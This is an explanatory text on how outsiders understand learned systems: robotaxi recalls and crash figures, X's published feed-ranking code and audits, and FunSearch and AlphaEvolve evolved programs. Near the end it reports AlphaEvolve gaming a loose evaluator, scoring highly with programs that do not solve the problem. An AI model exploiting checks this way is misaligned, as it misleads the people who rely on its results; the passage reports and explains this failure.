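After the June recall, the safety researcher Phil Koopman asked in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* why Waymo had tried quick fixes first and called the problems safety defects only later. Waymo presents its recalls as evidence that its safety process works. AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) lists earlier recalls for flooded roads, stopped school buses, gates, telephone poles and towed vehicles, and concludes that the company keeps finding its blind spots on the road. The November incidents support Koopman's worry about fixes, at least for construction zones, because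 the behaviour continued despite whatever Waymo changed after May.

### What outsiders can find out

A recall filing has to describe the defect, and Tesla did so more specifically than Waymo. Tesla's 2022 filing listed seven conditions and a speed range. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that its cars had entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the zone. The first explanation suggests that a car detected the closure and entered anyway, and the second that it never recognised the closure. These faults have different remedies, but "and/or" leaves readers unable to tell which one explains a given incident. Waymo's engineers may know more than they put in the filing. But while a person can fully describe a switch in the code in a page, it may be impossible to describe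 a learned behaviour that completely.

Investigators can establish some facts about a crash without understanding the network. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Tesla Model 3 that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the automated system, so the driver was controlling the speed. If the network had been in control, investigators could not have learned from the pedal why it accelerated.

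The public usually has only video and crash reports. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three video links as the petitioner's evidence. A year earlier, the agency had begun investigating 2.88 million Teslas over red-light violations and wrong-way lane changes, based on 58 reports that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to a Xinhua story in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

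The regulator, NHTSA, can ask a company for more information. In September 2026 it opened an audit of the Cybercab, Tesla's new taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) states that the audit will examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's claim that the car meets federal standards. Even with full access to a network's weights, the agency would see the same table of numbers that Tesla's engineers see. The recordings, test results and readable side outputs would probably be more useful.

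### Why the crash figures don't settle the argument

Waymo's strongest evidence is its crash record. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This compares crash rates, so if human drivers had 5 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would have 0.9. According to kvynlim's outline, *Waymo Safety Methodology*, Waymo also breaks its figures down by city and type of crash, gives confidence intervals and lets people download the data.

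Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on the human rate it chose for comparison, but the difference is large. The result is also compatible with the problems on freeways. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury in connection with the closed-lane recall, so the cars' entries into closed lanes do not add to an injury-crash rate, however dangerous they were for road workers.

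Elluswamy said in 2026 that over 10 billion miles, driving with FSD was twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually. In nearly all of those cars a person was watching the road and could take over, so the figure measures the network and its supervisor together, whereas Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, use detailed maps and drive in a limited number of cities, while Tesla relies on cameras and sells its system in many countries. Any of these differences could affect the crash rate as much as the choice between one network and several modules.

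Even figures from a single company can be misleading. Musk once praised a steep rise in how far FSD drove between critical driver interventions. Fortune found that the figure for city driving alone rose much less, from 21 miles to 40. Some of the older versions in the comparison still used written code on highways, and the newest software ran on only some of the cars. Stockfish's developers could measure what their network added by playing the same engine with and without it. A comparable test for cars would need the same vehicles, sensors and roads, with only the planner changed.

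## X's feed: what published code reveals when a trained model ranks the posts

Tesla and Waymo keep their driving software private, so outsiders judge it mostly from videos, recall filings and crash figures. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which picks posts for each user. When X first released the code in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that anyone interested could now determine "with reasonable accuracy" what the feed would probably show. The later releases cover two different systems.

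| Release | Contents |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The original code, with an update in July |
| September 2025 | A large update of the same code, adding labels from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI |
| January 2026 | A separate, rewritten system with a new ranking model |
| May 2026 | A small working copy of the new model, plus code for classifying posts and placing ads |
| August 2026 | The ranking weights and many of the filtering rules |

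### How the feed picks posts

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, traced how the 2025 version of X's software builds a feed. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others found through models of people's interests. A trained model then predicts how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. Ordinary code multiplies each probability by a number that sets how much that reaction counts, then adds up the results. Filters, some applied before scoring and some after, remove posts that are too old, already seen or marked as unsafe. Finally, the software mixes in advertisements.

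Engineers call the multipliers weights too, but people choose these ranking weights, whereas training sets the weights inside the model. Twitter documented a set of ranking weights in 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists four of them by name, and Social Media Today gives the value for a reply that the post's author then engages with. Here is part of the sum for a post with made-up probabilities:

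| Reaction | Predicted probability | Ranking weight | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Retweet | 2% | 1 | 0.020 |
| Click on a profile | 0.5% | 12 | 0.060 |
| Reply | 1% | 13.5 | 0.135 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 0.2% | 75 | 0.150 |
| Total | | | 0.415 |

A like is 50 times as probable here as a reply that the post's author engages with, but it adds only a third as much to the score.

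In the 2023 release, a reply counts as much as 27 likes or 13.5 retweets, since the documented weights are 13.5 for a reply, 0.5 for a like and 1 for a retweet. Bekavac and Mayer's audit correctly gives 27 likes, but Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, gives 27 retweets. A reply that the author engages with counts as much as 150 likes or 75 retweets. These multiples apply to predicted reactions, not to those a post has already received. Raising the predicted chance of a reply by one percentage point adds as much to a post's score as raising the predicted chance of a like by 27 points.

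It is unclear whether Twitter ever ran the feed with exactly these values. *Engagement Weight Calculator* notes that they come from a separate repository for the machine-learning code. In the main code, every ranking weight defaults to 0.0, and the live service supplies the actual values.

### What outsiders found in 2023

Readers quickly found labels in the code that marked whether a post's author was Elon Musk, a prominent Democrat or a prominent Republican. Messing, who studies social media data, found that these labels were used to collect statistics, not to rank posts. Twitter's engineers used a testing platform to decide which changes to release, and the labels let them see how a change affected Musk's posts or each party's. The statistics could still influence the feed, because if engineers drop every change that lowers Musk's figures, the feed will come to favour him even though no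 line of code explicitly does so. Twitter deleted the labels from the public code within about a day, but that doesn't show whether it stopped collecting the figures.

The code boosted paying users much more directly. Anyone could buy a blue checkmark by subscribing, and the code multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for people who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. For a follower, the post in the example above would go from 0.415 to 1.66. The score only decides the order of posts, so quadrupling it doesn't necessarily quadruple the number of readers. The boost would move this post ahead of competing posts that score 0.5, but not ahead of any that score above 2.

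People also misread clear passages of the code because they mistook which part of the system used them. Some reported that Twitter was suppressing posts about Ukraine, but Messing found that the passage they cited belonged to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product, and probably concerned only misinformation about crises. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* quotes another claim, that a like boosted a post 30-fold, a retweet 20-fold and a reply not at all. Messing explained that parameters then circulating as ranking weights belonged to a search tool that helps fetch candidate posts. Anyone who followed this claim would have sought likes, although the documented weights favoured replies.

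According to Social Media Today, Twitter said it had left the training data and the model's weights out of the code it published. That is a serious gap if the Knight First Amendment Institute is right that data matters more than code. The institute argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets, because the data contains the patterns in users' behaviour.

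### Tracing the feed backwards

Bekavac and Mayer's audit covers the September 2025 update of the older code, and not the system that X published in 2026. The older code runs to about 615,000 lines, spread over dozens of services, so reading it from start to finish was not practical. The two researchers started from X's public statements, which they used only to choose what to look at, and then worked backwards from the finished timeline:

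1. List the components that X describes as live or recently changed.
2. Begin at the code that assembles the timeline and follow its connections to each of these components.
3. Discard any component that the live feed never reaches.
4. Follow every piece of information a component uses back to its origin, until the trail ends inside the published code or leaves it.
5. Grade the component by how much an outsider can inspect, and record each point where the trail leaves.

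They used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references across files, and checked every claim about the code themselves. They found 13 points where code that runs depends on something X had not published.

| Level | What an outsider can see | Example | Where the trail leaves the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The formula for an account's reputation score | Nowhere |
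| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the numbers in use | The reduction for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow | Settings for computing reputation; the values of 30 ranking weights; the switches that turn components on |
| Interface only | Which result the code asks for, but not how anything produces it | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post | Two ranking models; scores for shared interests; the process that makes Grok's labels; Grok's topic codes; an index of "evergreen" videos |
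| Opaque | A name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra chances to become candidates | That table; the definitions of Grok's labels; the source of checkmarks other than the blue one; the product behind a row of videos |

The reputation formula shows what the top level allows. It takes a number r, which measures how well connected an account is among those who follow it, and computes

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(r),

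rounded and kept between 0 and 100. For r = 0.0001 this gives 82, and anyone can check it on a pocket calculator. Further code lowers the score of accounts that follow far more people than follow them. But in the 2025 feed the reputation score is only an input to the ranking model, and nobody outside X can tell how much the model uses it.

The researchers also traced how a single reply from an account with a blue checkmark reaches someone who doesn't follow that account. One of about 35 sources supplies the post, and fixed rules check that it is less than 48 hours old and that the viewer hasn't seen it. An unpublished model called Navi receives the checkmark along with other information and predicts 15 reactions. With the published defaults, code then multiplies the post's score by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the author and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves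 0.5625 of the original score. X can change both numbers without changing the code. If X has switched them on, four more filters then remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

X's release includes whole sections of code from 2023 that the feed never runs. These sections refer to 36 settings that no longer exist anywhere in the release. If the researchers had not discarded the unused code, they would have reported those settings as further gaps. They might also have concluded that paying users are still exempt from a rule about which strangers' posts people see, because the code for that exemption is still there.

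### Rules that depend on undefined labels

The filter that removes posts Grok labels as spam is one of the easiest parts of the code to read, but the release doesn't define "spam", "slop" or "low quality". In 2023 Twitter had at least published the training code and the eight category names of a classifier for abusive posts, though not its weights. By 2025 some of these decisions depended on Grok, and the feed's code received only Grok's output.

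A label's name is weak evidence of what it covers, as it was in Cyc. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Meta. Files from its personal agent Muse, which someone posted online in September 2026, show that the agent gets the explanation "safety blocklist" when it can't open certain websites. The blocked sites include those of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Grok also labels posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for statistics, and the researchers found no filter or score in the release that uses it. The software can also record how many posts of each kind it showed to a particular user, but this logging is off by default. The published code doesn't show whether X has turned it on or what X does with the counts.

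### The rewritten system

On 20 January 2026 X published the code for its new system, in which a transformer called Phoenix ranks the posts. X adapted Phoenix from an early version of Grok. In the accompanying description, X (2026) says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that people design for a model, like the old reputation score. Phoenix works instead from the posts a user has liked, replied to or shared, and learns from them what that user is likely to do next.

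Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that several researchers, including John Thickstun of Cornell University, considered the code "redacted". PPC Land reported that Musk had committed X to monthly releases, but the first update in X's notes is dated 15 May. That update included a miniature, two-layer Phoenix that outsiders can run. It helps people learn how the parts fit together, but it can't show them how X would score a post, because the small model has different weights and, as Machine Learning At Scale points out, probably also finds its candidates more simply.

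The 13 August release was much more informative. Antipov (2026) writes in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that it added the working ranking weights and the code that filters posts. It made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

It also made clear how many written rules remain around the trained model. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through that its writer prepared with the help of AI, describes these among others:

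- The score of each further post by the same author shrinks. The first keeps all of it, the second 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ⁻¹ for an author's nth post.
- Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
- One little-seen post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers can move up to around the 15th place.
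- A reply normally has a ranking weight of 5. For an original post by someone who follows the user and whom the user follows back, it is 20.
- A rule for Brazil's 2026 elections keeps certain posts out of recommendations, and the programmers quoted the relevant law above it.

Before any of this, filters remove duplicates, the user's own posts, posts by blocked accounts, and posts containing words the user has muted. X's claim about features may well be true of what goes into Phoenix, since X's description limits the claim to judging relevance. But much of how the feed behaves depends on numbers that people wrote and can change one at a time. An engineer who raised the 62.5% would know exactly which scores would go up, but not which posts would lose their places.

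The designers also built a guarantee into the trained part. Inside Phoenix, candidate posts can't influence each other, so a post gets the same score whichever other posts are in the batch. Like DeepSeek's constraint on its mixing tables, this holds for any weights. It lets X reuse scores it has already computed when someone refreshes the feed within three minutes.

People kept misreading the formula after X published the real weights. The August code gives a report a weight of −234 and a like a weight of 0.5, and people soon claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. The programmers answered in a long comment in the code. The −234 multiplies the predicted chance that the user whose feed is being ranked will report the post. That chance is normally tiny. If it is 1 in 10,000, it takes 0.0234 off the score, while a 10% chance of a like adds 0.05. The formula doesn't count actual reports, though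 they might still hurt a post in other ways, such as through moderation.

X still withholds the weights of the full Phoenix model, the prompts for the models that classify posts, the auction that selects ads, and several of the cutoffs for severe content.

### Withheld, or hard to read

Secrecy and the difficulty of interpreting a trained model both prevent outsiders from understanding the feed, and publishing more fixes only the secrecy. X withheld the ranking weights until August, and once it released them anyone could see that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. If X published the weights of the full Phoenix model, people would have a very long table of numbers but still not know whether the model favours anyone.

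In 2023, X's boost for paying users consisted of the numbers 4 and 2 in a settings file. Readers found it within hours, and X could change it by editing those numbers. The 2025 code has no such boost, but it passes the checkmark to the ranking model as an input. The model may have learned to favour subscribers, to disfavour them or to ignore the checkmark, and nobody could tell which by reading the code. In comments on the January 2026 release, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research argued that such code is less transparent than it looks, because a bias that programmers would once have had to write can now come from training. He also says the earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's posts. That claim goes further than Messing's finding that the labels only produced statistics, but Wiedemann's argument about training doesn't depend on it.

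With the full model, people could at least run experiments. Bekavac and Mayer suggest scoring pairs of posts that are identical except for the checkmark. The average difference in score would measure the checkmark's effect, even if nobody understood the weights. Interpretability methods might then explain part of that effect, as they partly explained how Leela's chess network works.

Grok's labels would be harder to reproduce. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an auditor with the exact prompt and weights might still get a different label from the one that led to a post's removal. X creates each label once and stores it, so auditors would also need the stored labels.

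It is reasonable to withhold some details, because spammers would benefit from knowing the exact threshold at which a filter acts. Messing worried that even names such as "HighCryptospamScore" might give scammers hints. But outsiders can't judge which omissions are justified in this way.

People who read the published code also cannot confirm that it is the code X runs. In July 2026 Musk promised to open all of X's code and to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Meanwhile, Pensler's *Auf GitHub* describes a settings page called "Under the Hood", where X users who posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file about how the ranking system treated their account and posts. The file lists any labels that X applied. It may show that a filter marked a post as spam, but probably not why.

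### What EU law allows people to demand

X chose what to publish and when. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives others some rights that don't depend on X's goodwill. The strictest rules apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, and Bekavac and Mayer set out the parts that matter for feeds:

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommendations in plain language |
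| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms must assess and reduce risks from their design, for example to elections or to children |
| 38 | They must offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling |
| 40(3) | Regulators can require them to explain the design and logic of their recommendation systems |
| 40(4) | Approved researchers can get non-public data that they need to study these risks |

The Act doesn't list source code among the data researchers can request, but Article 40(4) doesn't exclude it, so researchers could use the 13 gaps in the audit as a list of requests. A researcher who wants to know whether X gives paying users more reach could ask for the model's scores with and without the checkmark, which is far more specific than asking how the algorithm works.

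In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including its failure to give researchers proper access to data they had a right to. The other two concerned its advertising archive and the design of its blue checkmark, which suggests that X has verified someone who may only have paid. The decision did not deal with how X ranks posts.

An explanation under Article 27 can also be accurate but leave out most of what people want to know. For example, X could truthfully write that the feed depends mainly on a user's past likes, replies and shares.

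### Testing the feed from outside

Researchers can also study the feed by watching what it shows. In a sock-puppet audit, they create accounts that behave in controlled ways and compare their feeds. One such audit during the 2024 US presidential election found that new accounts saw more right-leaning content by default. Twitter's own researchers had earlier found that the algorithm increased the mainstream right's reach more than the left's in six of the seven countries they compared. In a randomised experiment, ranking by predicted engagement amplified emotional posts that were hostile to people on the other political side. Researchers could measure these effects without reading the ranking model, and reading the code would not have revealed them.

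Such tests can't easily show the cause. A feed might lean to the right because of the candidate posts it starts with, the ranking weights, the boost for subscribers or what users like to click on, and each would need a different remedy. Code helps narrow down the cause, because someone who knows that a rule cuts the score of an author's second post to 62.5% can remove that effect from the results before looking for others.

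Neither method has been easy to apply. Twitter raised the price of large-scale data access to about $500,000 a year around the time of its first code release. Of the 176 studies of algorithms in a 2025 review, only one examined source code, and that one was about news apps. Results also go out of date quickly. Musk said in 2023 that the company would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited received only two substantial public updates in the two and a half years after its release.

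## FunSearch: readable programs found by automated search

Unlike the training that produced X's ranking model, an automated search can produce program code, which people can at least read line by line. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, pairs a language model that proposes short programs with ordinary software that scores them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it to find new results in mathematics and better rules for packing items into bins, and reported in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) that its programs "tend to be interpretable". Two computer scientists in France later analysed the packing programs and disagreed with that description.

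### The loop

FunSearch looks for one short function inside a larger program that people have written.

1. People write an evaluator, which runs a candidate function on test problems and returns a score. They also write the surrounding program and a simple first version of the function.
2. The software picks two functions from its store, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt with the worse one first.
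3. The language model continues the series by writing another function.
4. The evaluator runs the new function. The software discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise stores it with its score.
5. The loop repeats, about a million times in the published experiments.

A search like this can get stuck improving one mediocre idea. FunSearch therefore divides its stored functions into separate groups. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the groups and restarts each with a good function from a surviving group.

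| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Language model | Trained beforehand, with weights that stay fixed during the search |
| Evaluator, surrounding program, first function, rules for choosing examples | Written by people |
| Final function | Found by comparing scores |

Gradient descent produced the language model, but the search uses no gradients, so the final function is search-found. Older program-search systems edited code with operations that experts had to design for each problem. A language model has learned from a lot of human code, so more of its edits make sense.

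### Packing four items

In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and a program has to place each one before the next arrives, using as few bins as possible. A common rule, called best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues started the search from this rule, written as one line of code that gives each bin a score of minus the space that would be left in it.

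One of the functions FunSearch found, called c12, is for bins that hold 150 and items with whole-number sizes from 20 to 100, all equally likely. It also scores each bin by the space that would be left:

| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

The item goes in the bin with the highest score, or in the first such bin if several tie. Suppose items of size 70, 65, 80 and 85 arrive in that order.

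| Item | Best fit | c12 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Opens bin A, 80 left | Opens bin A, 80 left |
| 65 | Bin A, 15 left | Opens bin B, 85 left |
| 80 | Opens bin B, 70 left | Bin A, full |
| 85 | Opens bin C, 65 left | Bin B, full |

Best fit puts the second item in bin A, but c12 puts it in an empty bin. Bin A would have 15 left, which c12 scores at 0.97, while an empty bin scores 0.99. By the end, c12 has filled two bins exactly and best fit has used three. But this order of items suits c12. If the second item had been the last, best fit would have needed one bin and c12 two.

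On the largest problems in a standard test collection, best fit used 4.94% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's function used 2.47% more than that minimum. The gap was wider when item sizes followed a Weibull distribution in which most items are medium-sized and few are very small. With 100,000 such items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than the minimum, and a second FunSearch function used 0.03% more.

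### Reading the functions

In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) asked whether someone who read these functions could have predicted that they would beat best fit.

For c12 they found the answer fairly easily. An empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99, so the scores from 0.9 to 0.98 never win, and about ten lines of the code never affect a choice. The rest of the code follows a simple rule. If the item would leave 7 or less in some bin, c12 puts it there, and otherwise it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 left. This works because no item is smaller than 20. A bin with 15 left, for example, can never take another item, so it's better to wait for one that fills the bin or nearly fills it.

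Herrmann and Pallez wrote a tidier version of this rule and tried it on 1,000 sets of 500 items. Their version used the same number of bins as c12 in 68.8% of the sets and differed by fewer than two bins in the rest. Both rules used about 2% fewer bins than best fit. With fewer than 90 items, c12 did worse than best fit on average, as in the example that stops after two items.

The Weibull function, c14, is much shorter but much harder to understand. If s is the size of the item, b the space in a bin before packing and c the capacity of an empty bin, it does the following:

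- It gives each bin the score (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.
- It reverses the sign of the score for every bin that the item would not fill exactly.
- It subtracts from each bin's score the score of the previous bin in the list.

Without the subtraction, a reader could work out what c14 does. An item goes into a bin that it fills exactly, because only such a bin has a positive score. If there is no such bin, the item nearly always goes into the emptiest one, which means opening a new bin. This would pack items very badly, since most would get a bin to themselves.

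The subtraction somehow turns this into a function that beats best fit, and it does so by making each bin's score depend on its neighbour. Suppose an item of 20 arrives when two part-filled bins have 30 and 60 left, and empty bins hold 100. The formula gives these scores, rounded to whole numbers:

| Order of the bins | Before the subtraction | After the subtraction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 60, empty | −247, −89, −26 | −247, 158, 63 | The bin with 60 left |
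| 60, 30, empty | −89, −247, −26 | −89, −158, 221 | A new bin |

For the same item and bins, the choice depends on the order of the list, even though that order doesn't affect how well the item fits.

Herrmann and Pallez then gave up on reading c14 and turned to experiments. They ran it on 50,000 items and compared each choice with that of worst fit, a rule that puts an item in the part-filled bin with the most room. When neither rule opened a new bin, the two usually chose the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit would have used an old one. Most of the old bins that c14 passed over would have had less than about 20 units of space left after the item was added.

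Roughly, c14 puts an item in a bin that it fills exactly. If there is no such bin, c14 uses the emptiest old bin if more than about 20 units of space would remain, and otherwise opens a new one. This is almost the same idea as c12, though the description fits c14 less closely than the tidier rule fits c12. The number 20 appears nowhere in c14's code. The researchers say they needed several rounds of experiments, of which they report only the successful ones, and that they would have studied a complete black box in the same way. c14 is only a few lines long, but it is the kind of tangle that Flint predicted would come from selecting only for performance.

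### Two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez then wrote the shared idea down as a rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

1. If the item would leave a or less in some bin, use the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin that would have at least b left.
3. If there is none, open a new bin.

They tried many values of a and b and compared the best pair with FunSearch's functions.

| Item sizes | a | b | Bins saved compared with best fit | Bins saved compared with FunSearch's function |
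|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread from 20 to 100 | 5 | 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% (c12) |
| Weibull | 1 | 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% (c14) |

The rule is only a tiny improvement over c14, but it is far easier to understand. Someone who learns that the smallest item will be 30 instead of 20 can guess that b should go up, whereas c14 has no number that obviously needs changing. Trying all the values took a few minutes on a laptop.

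The two-threshold rule also did better on other distributions of item sizes, including one where c14 did so badly that its results didn't fit on the chart. The comparison was uneven, though, because the researchers chose new thresholds for each distribution and left c14 unchanged. With fixed thresholds, their rule would be specialised too.

They also admit that it probably helped to know in advance that something better than best fit existed. A program nobody understands can therefore be useful as proof that an improvement is possible, and people can then look for a simpler way to get it.

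### What "interpretable" meant

The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to. Romera-Paredes and colleagues said their programs were easier to read and understand than "a list of numbers", and even c14 meets that standard. They had also noticed in 2023 that several packing functions use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, which is a good part of the explanation. Herrmann and Pallez use a stricter definition, under which a method is interpretable if a user can predict its results correctly and efficiently. People can read c14, but by this definition they do not understand it.

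In mathematics, reading the code led researchers to discover a symmetry. Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched for large collections of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s that satisfy certain rules. Such collections help set a lower limit on the cap set capacity, which describes how many points can fit in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. One function raised the lower limit from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read it, they noticed that it treated the 12 positions in each list as four groups of three. They then checked the resulting collection and found that it stayed the same when they rotated the positions within any group.

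They then restricted FunSearch to collections with this kind of symmetry. That left far fewer possibilities to search, so FunSearch could handle longer lists, and the limit rose to 2.2202. The largest collection contains 237,984 lists, too many for anyone to have spotted the pattern by reading them.

The symmetry was probably easier to find than c14's advantage because it belongs to a single fixed object that people could check directly, whereas a packing rule's advantage builds up over thousands of choices, each of which affects the next.

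### Larger programs and faulty evaluators

Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, AlphaEvolve, uses the same loop on a larger scale. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch evolved a single function of up to about 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change whole files with hundreds of lines, in any programming language. People mark the blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may edit. It uses stronger language models, gives them more information about earlier attempts, and needs thousands of proposals where FunSearch needed millions. It can also optimize for several scores at once.

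One of AlphaEvolve's programs found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best general method had needed 49. AlphaEvolve is now a commercial service, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists Gemini 4 models among those it can use. Customers still have to define the evaluator. Engineers also use this kind of search to improve the software around language models.

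Larger programs are harder to read, but this is sometimes acceptable to their users. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 and matched it in 36. For most of these problems, the mathematicians asked for a program that searches for the answer within a time limit, rather than one that constructs it directly, and scored the program by the best answer it found. They say such programs are hard to interpret, but people can still study and check the answer.

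When researchers using AlphaEvolve wanted a general formula, they asked it for a program that works for every size of the problem. They got more readable and more general programs by showing it good solutions for small sizes only. In one case, other AI systems turned the result into a computer-checked proof, which covers sizes that no evaluator had tested.

AlphaEvolve also learned to cheat, in the sense that it found programs with high scores that didn't solve the problem. Georgiev and colleagues give an example in which a function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checked only a finite set of points. A simple made-up case shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the evaluator checks only whole numbers and a program proposes

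f(x) = (x − 0.5)² − 0.1.

The function gives 0.15 at 0 and 1, and more at every other whole number, so it passes. But it gives −0.1 at x = 0.5. If programs score higher when the function goes negative, the search will tend to find such gaps, because it tries thousands of programs and keeps the ones that score well.

This is the same kind of failure as the format rule in *Ring-Zero*, which accepted answers followed by endless garbage. In both cases people wrote a check that was looser than what they wanted, and how the component was made didn't matter. A better evaluator can close a particular gap. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues rounded the numbers in each proposed method to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so a method that was only approximately right could not pass.

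Writing a good evaluator can take longer than running the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less. But the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, spent many months finding which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. People therefore put much of their effort into specifying what the program should do instead of writing it.

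### Landing a spacecraft

Evolved programs can also compete with neural networks at controlling a machine. In the game Lunar Lander, a controller receives eight numbers, including the craft's position, speed and angle, and decides which engine to fire. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared evolved programs with a network of about 10,000 weights, trained with PPO, a standard method. They counted a landing as successful if it earned a reward of at least 200.

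| Controller | Average reward | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 214 | 60% |
| Best evolved program, 59 lines | 143.6 | 70% |
| Programs evolved with FunSearch's prompts | 9.1 | 22% |

The best program came from a search whose prompts to the language model also described how earlier attempts had failed. That search made about 200 calls to the model, compared with 45 for the search with FunSearch's prompts, so the bottom row also reflects a smaller budget.

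The 70% is weak evidence that code lands more reliably than a network. The researchers give no range for that result, and they trained the network with default settings. The program's average reward was also much lower, since it tended either to land well or to fail completely.

The program's logic is easy to follow. It fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 1.0 at high altitude, 0.5 at middle altitude or 0.2 near the ground. An engineer who changes 0.5 to 0.4 knows that the craft will brake earlier at middle altitude. Nobody could get the same result by picking out one of the network's weights and changing it. But the engineer would still have to run the simulator to find out whether the craft lands, because the change would alter the craft's position at every later decision. Guo and colleagues say that people could formally verify such a program, though they don't report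 a proof.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared evolved programs with PPO networks more carefully in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, running each method five times. The programs roughly matched the networks on two small tasks. On landings not used in training or search, the programs scored 0.819 and the networks 0.846. In a car-racing game, the programs scored 96.4 and the networks 94.5.

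Hu and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students with a computer science background to review the programs. The students said they could understand the code and that its comments helped. This is encouraging, but people could easily say the same about c14's few lines of arithmetic. A better test would have asked the students to predict what the craft would do in a new situation.

### Searching for simple programs

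FunSearch favours shorter functions when it chooses examples, but short code can still be very hard to understand, as c14 shows. AlphaEvolve's users can reward simplicity more directly by including it in the score, for instance by having a language model grade it.

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to find simple programs that predict how players behave in rock-paper-scissors. They used records of 411 people playing 300 rounds against simple computer opponents, and had several language models play the same opponents. AlphaEvolve scored each program on how well it predicted a player's next move and on how hard its code was to understand, estimated from the number of operations and variables. The researchers then chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

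The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, records which move tends to follow which. If an opponent cycled through rock, paper and scissors, the counts would not reveal the pattern, because each move comes up a third of the time, but the record of which move follows which soon would. Both programs also track which replies have worked before, so the program for people has another way to detect the cycle. Gemini 2.5 Pro did win more often than people did.

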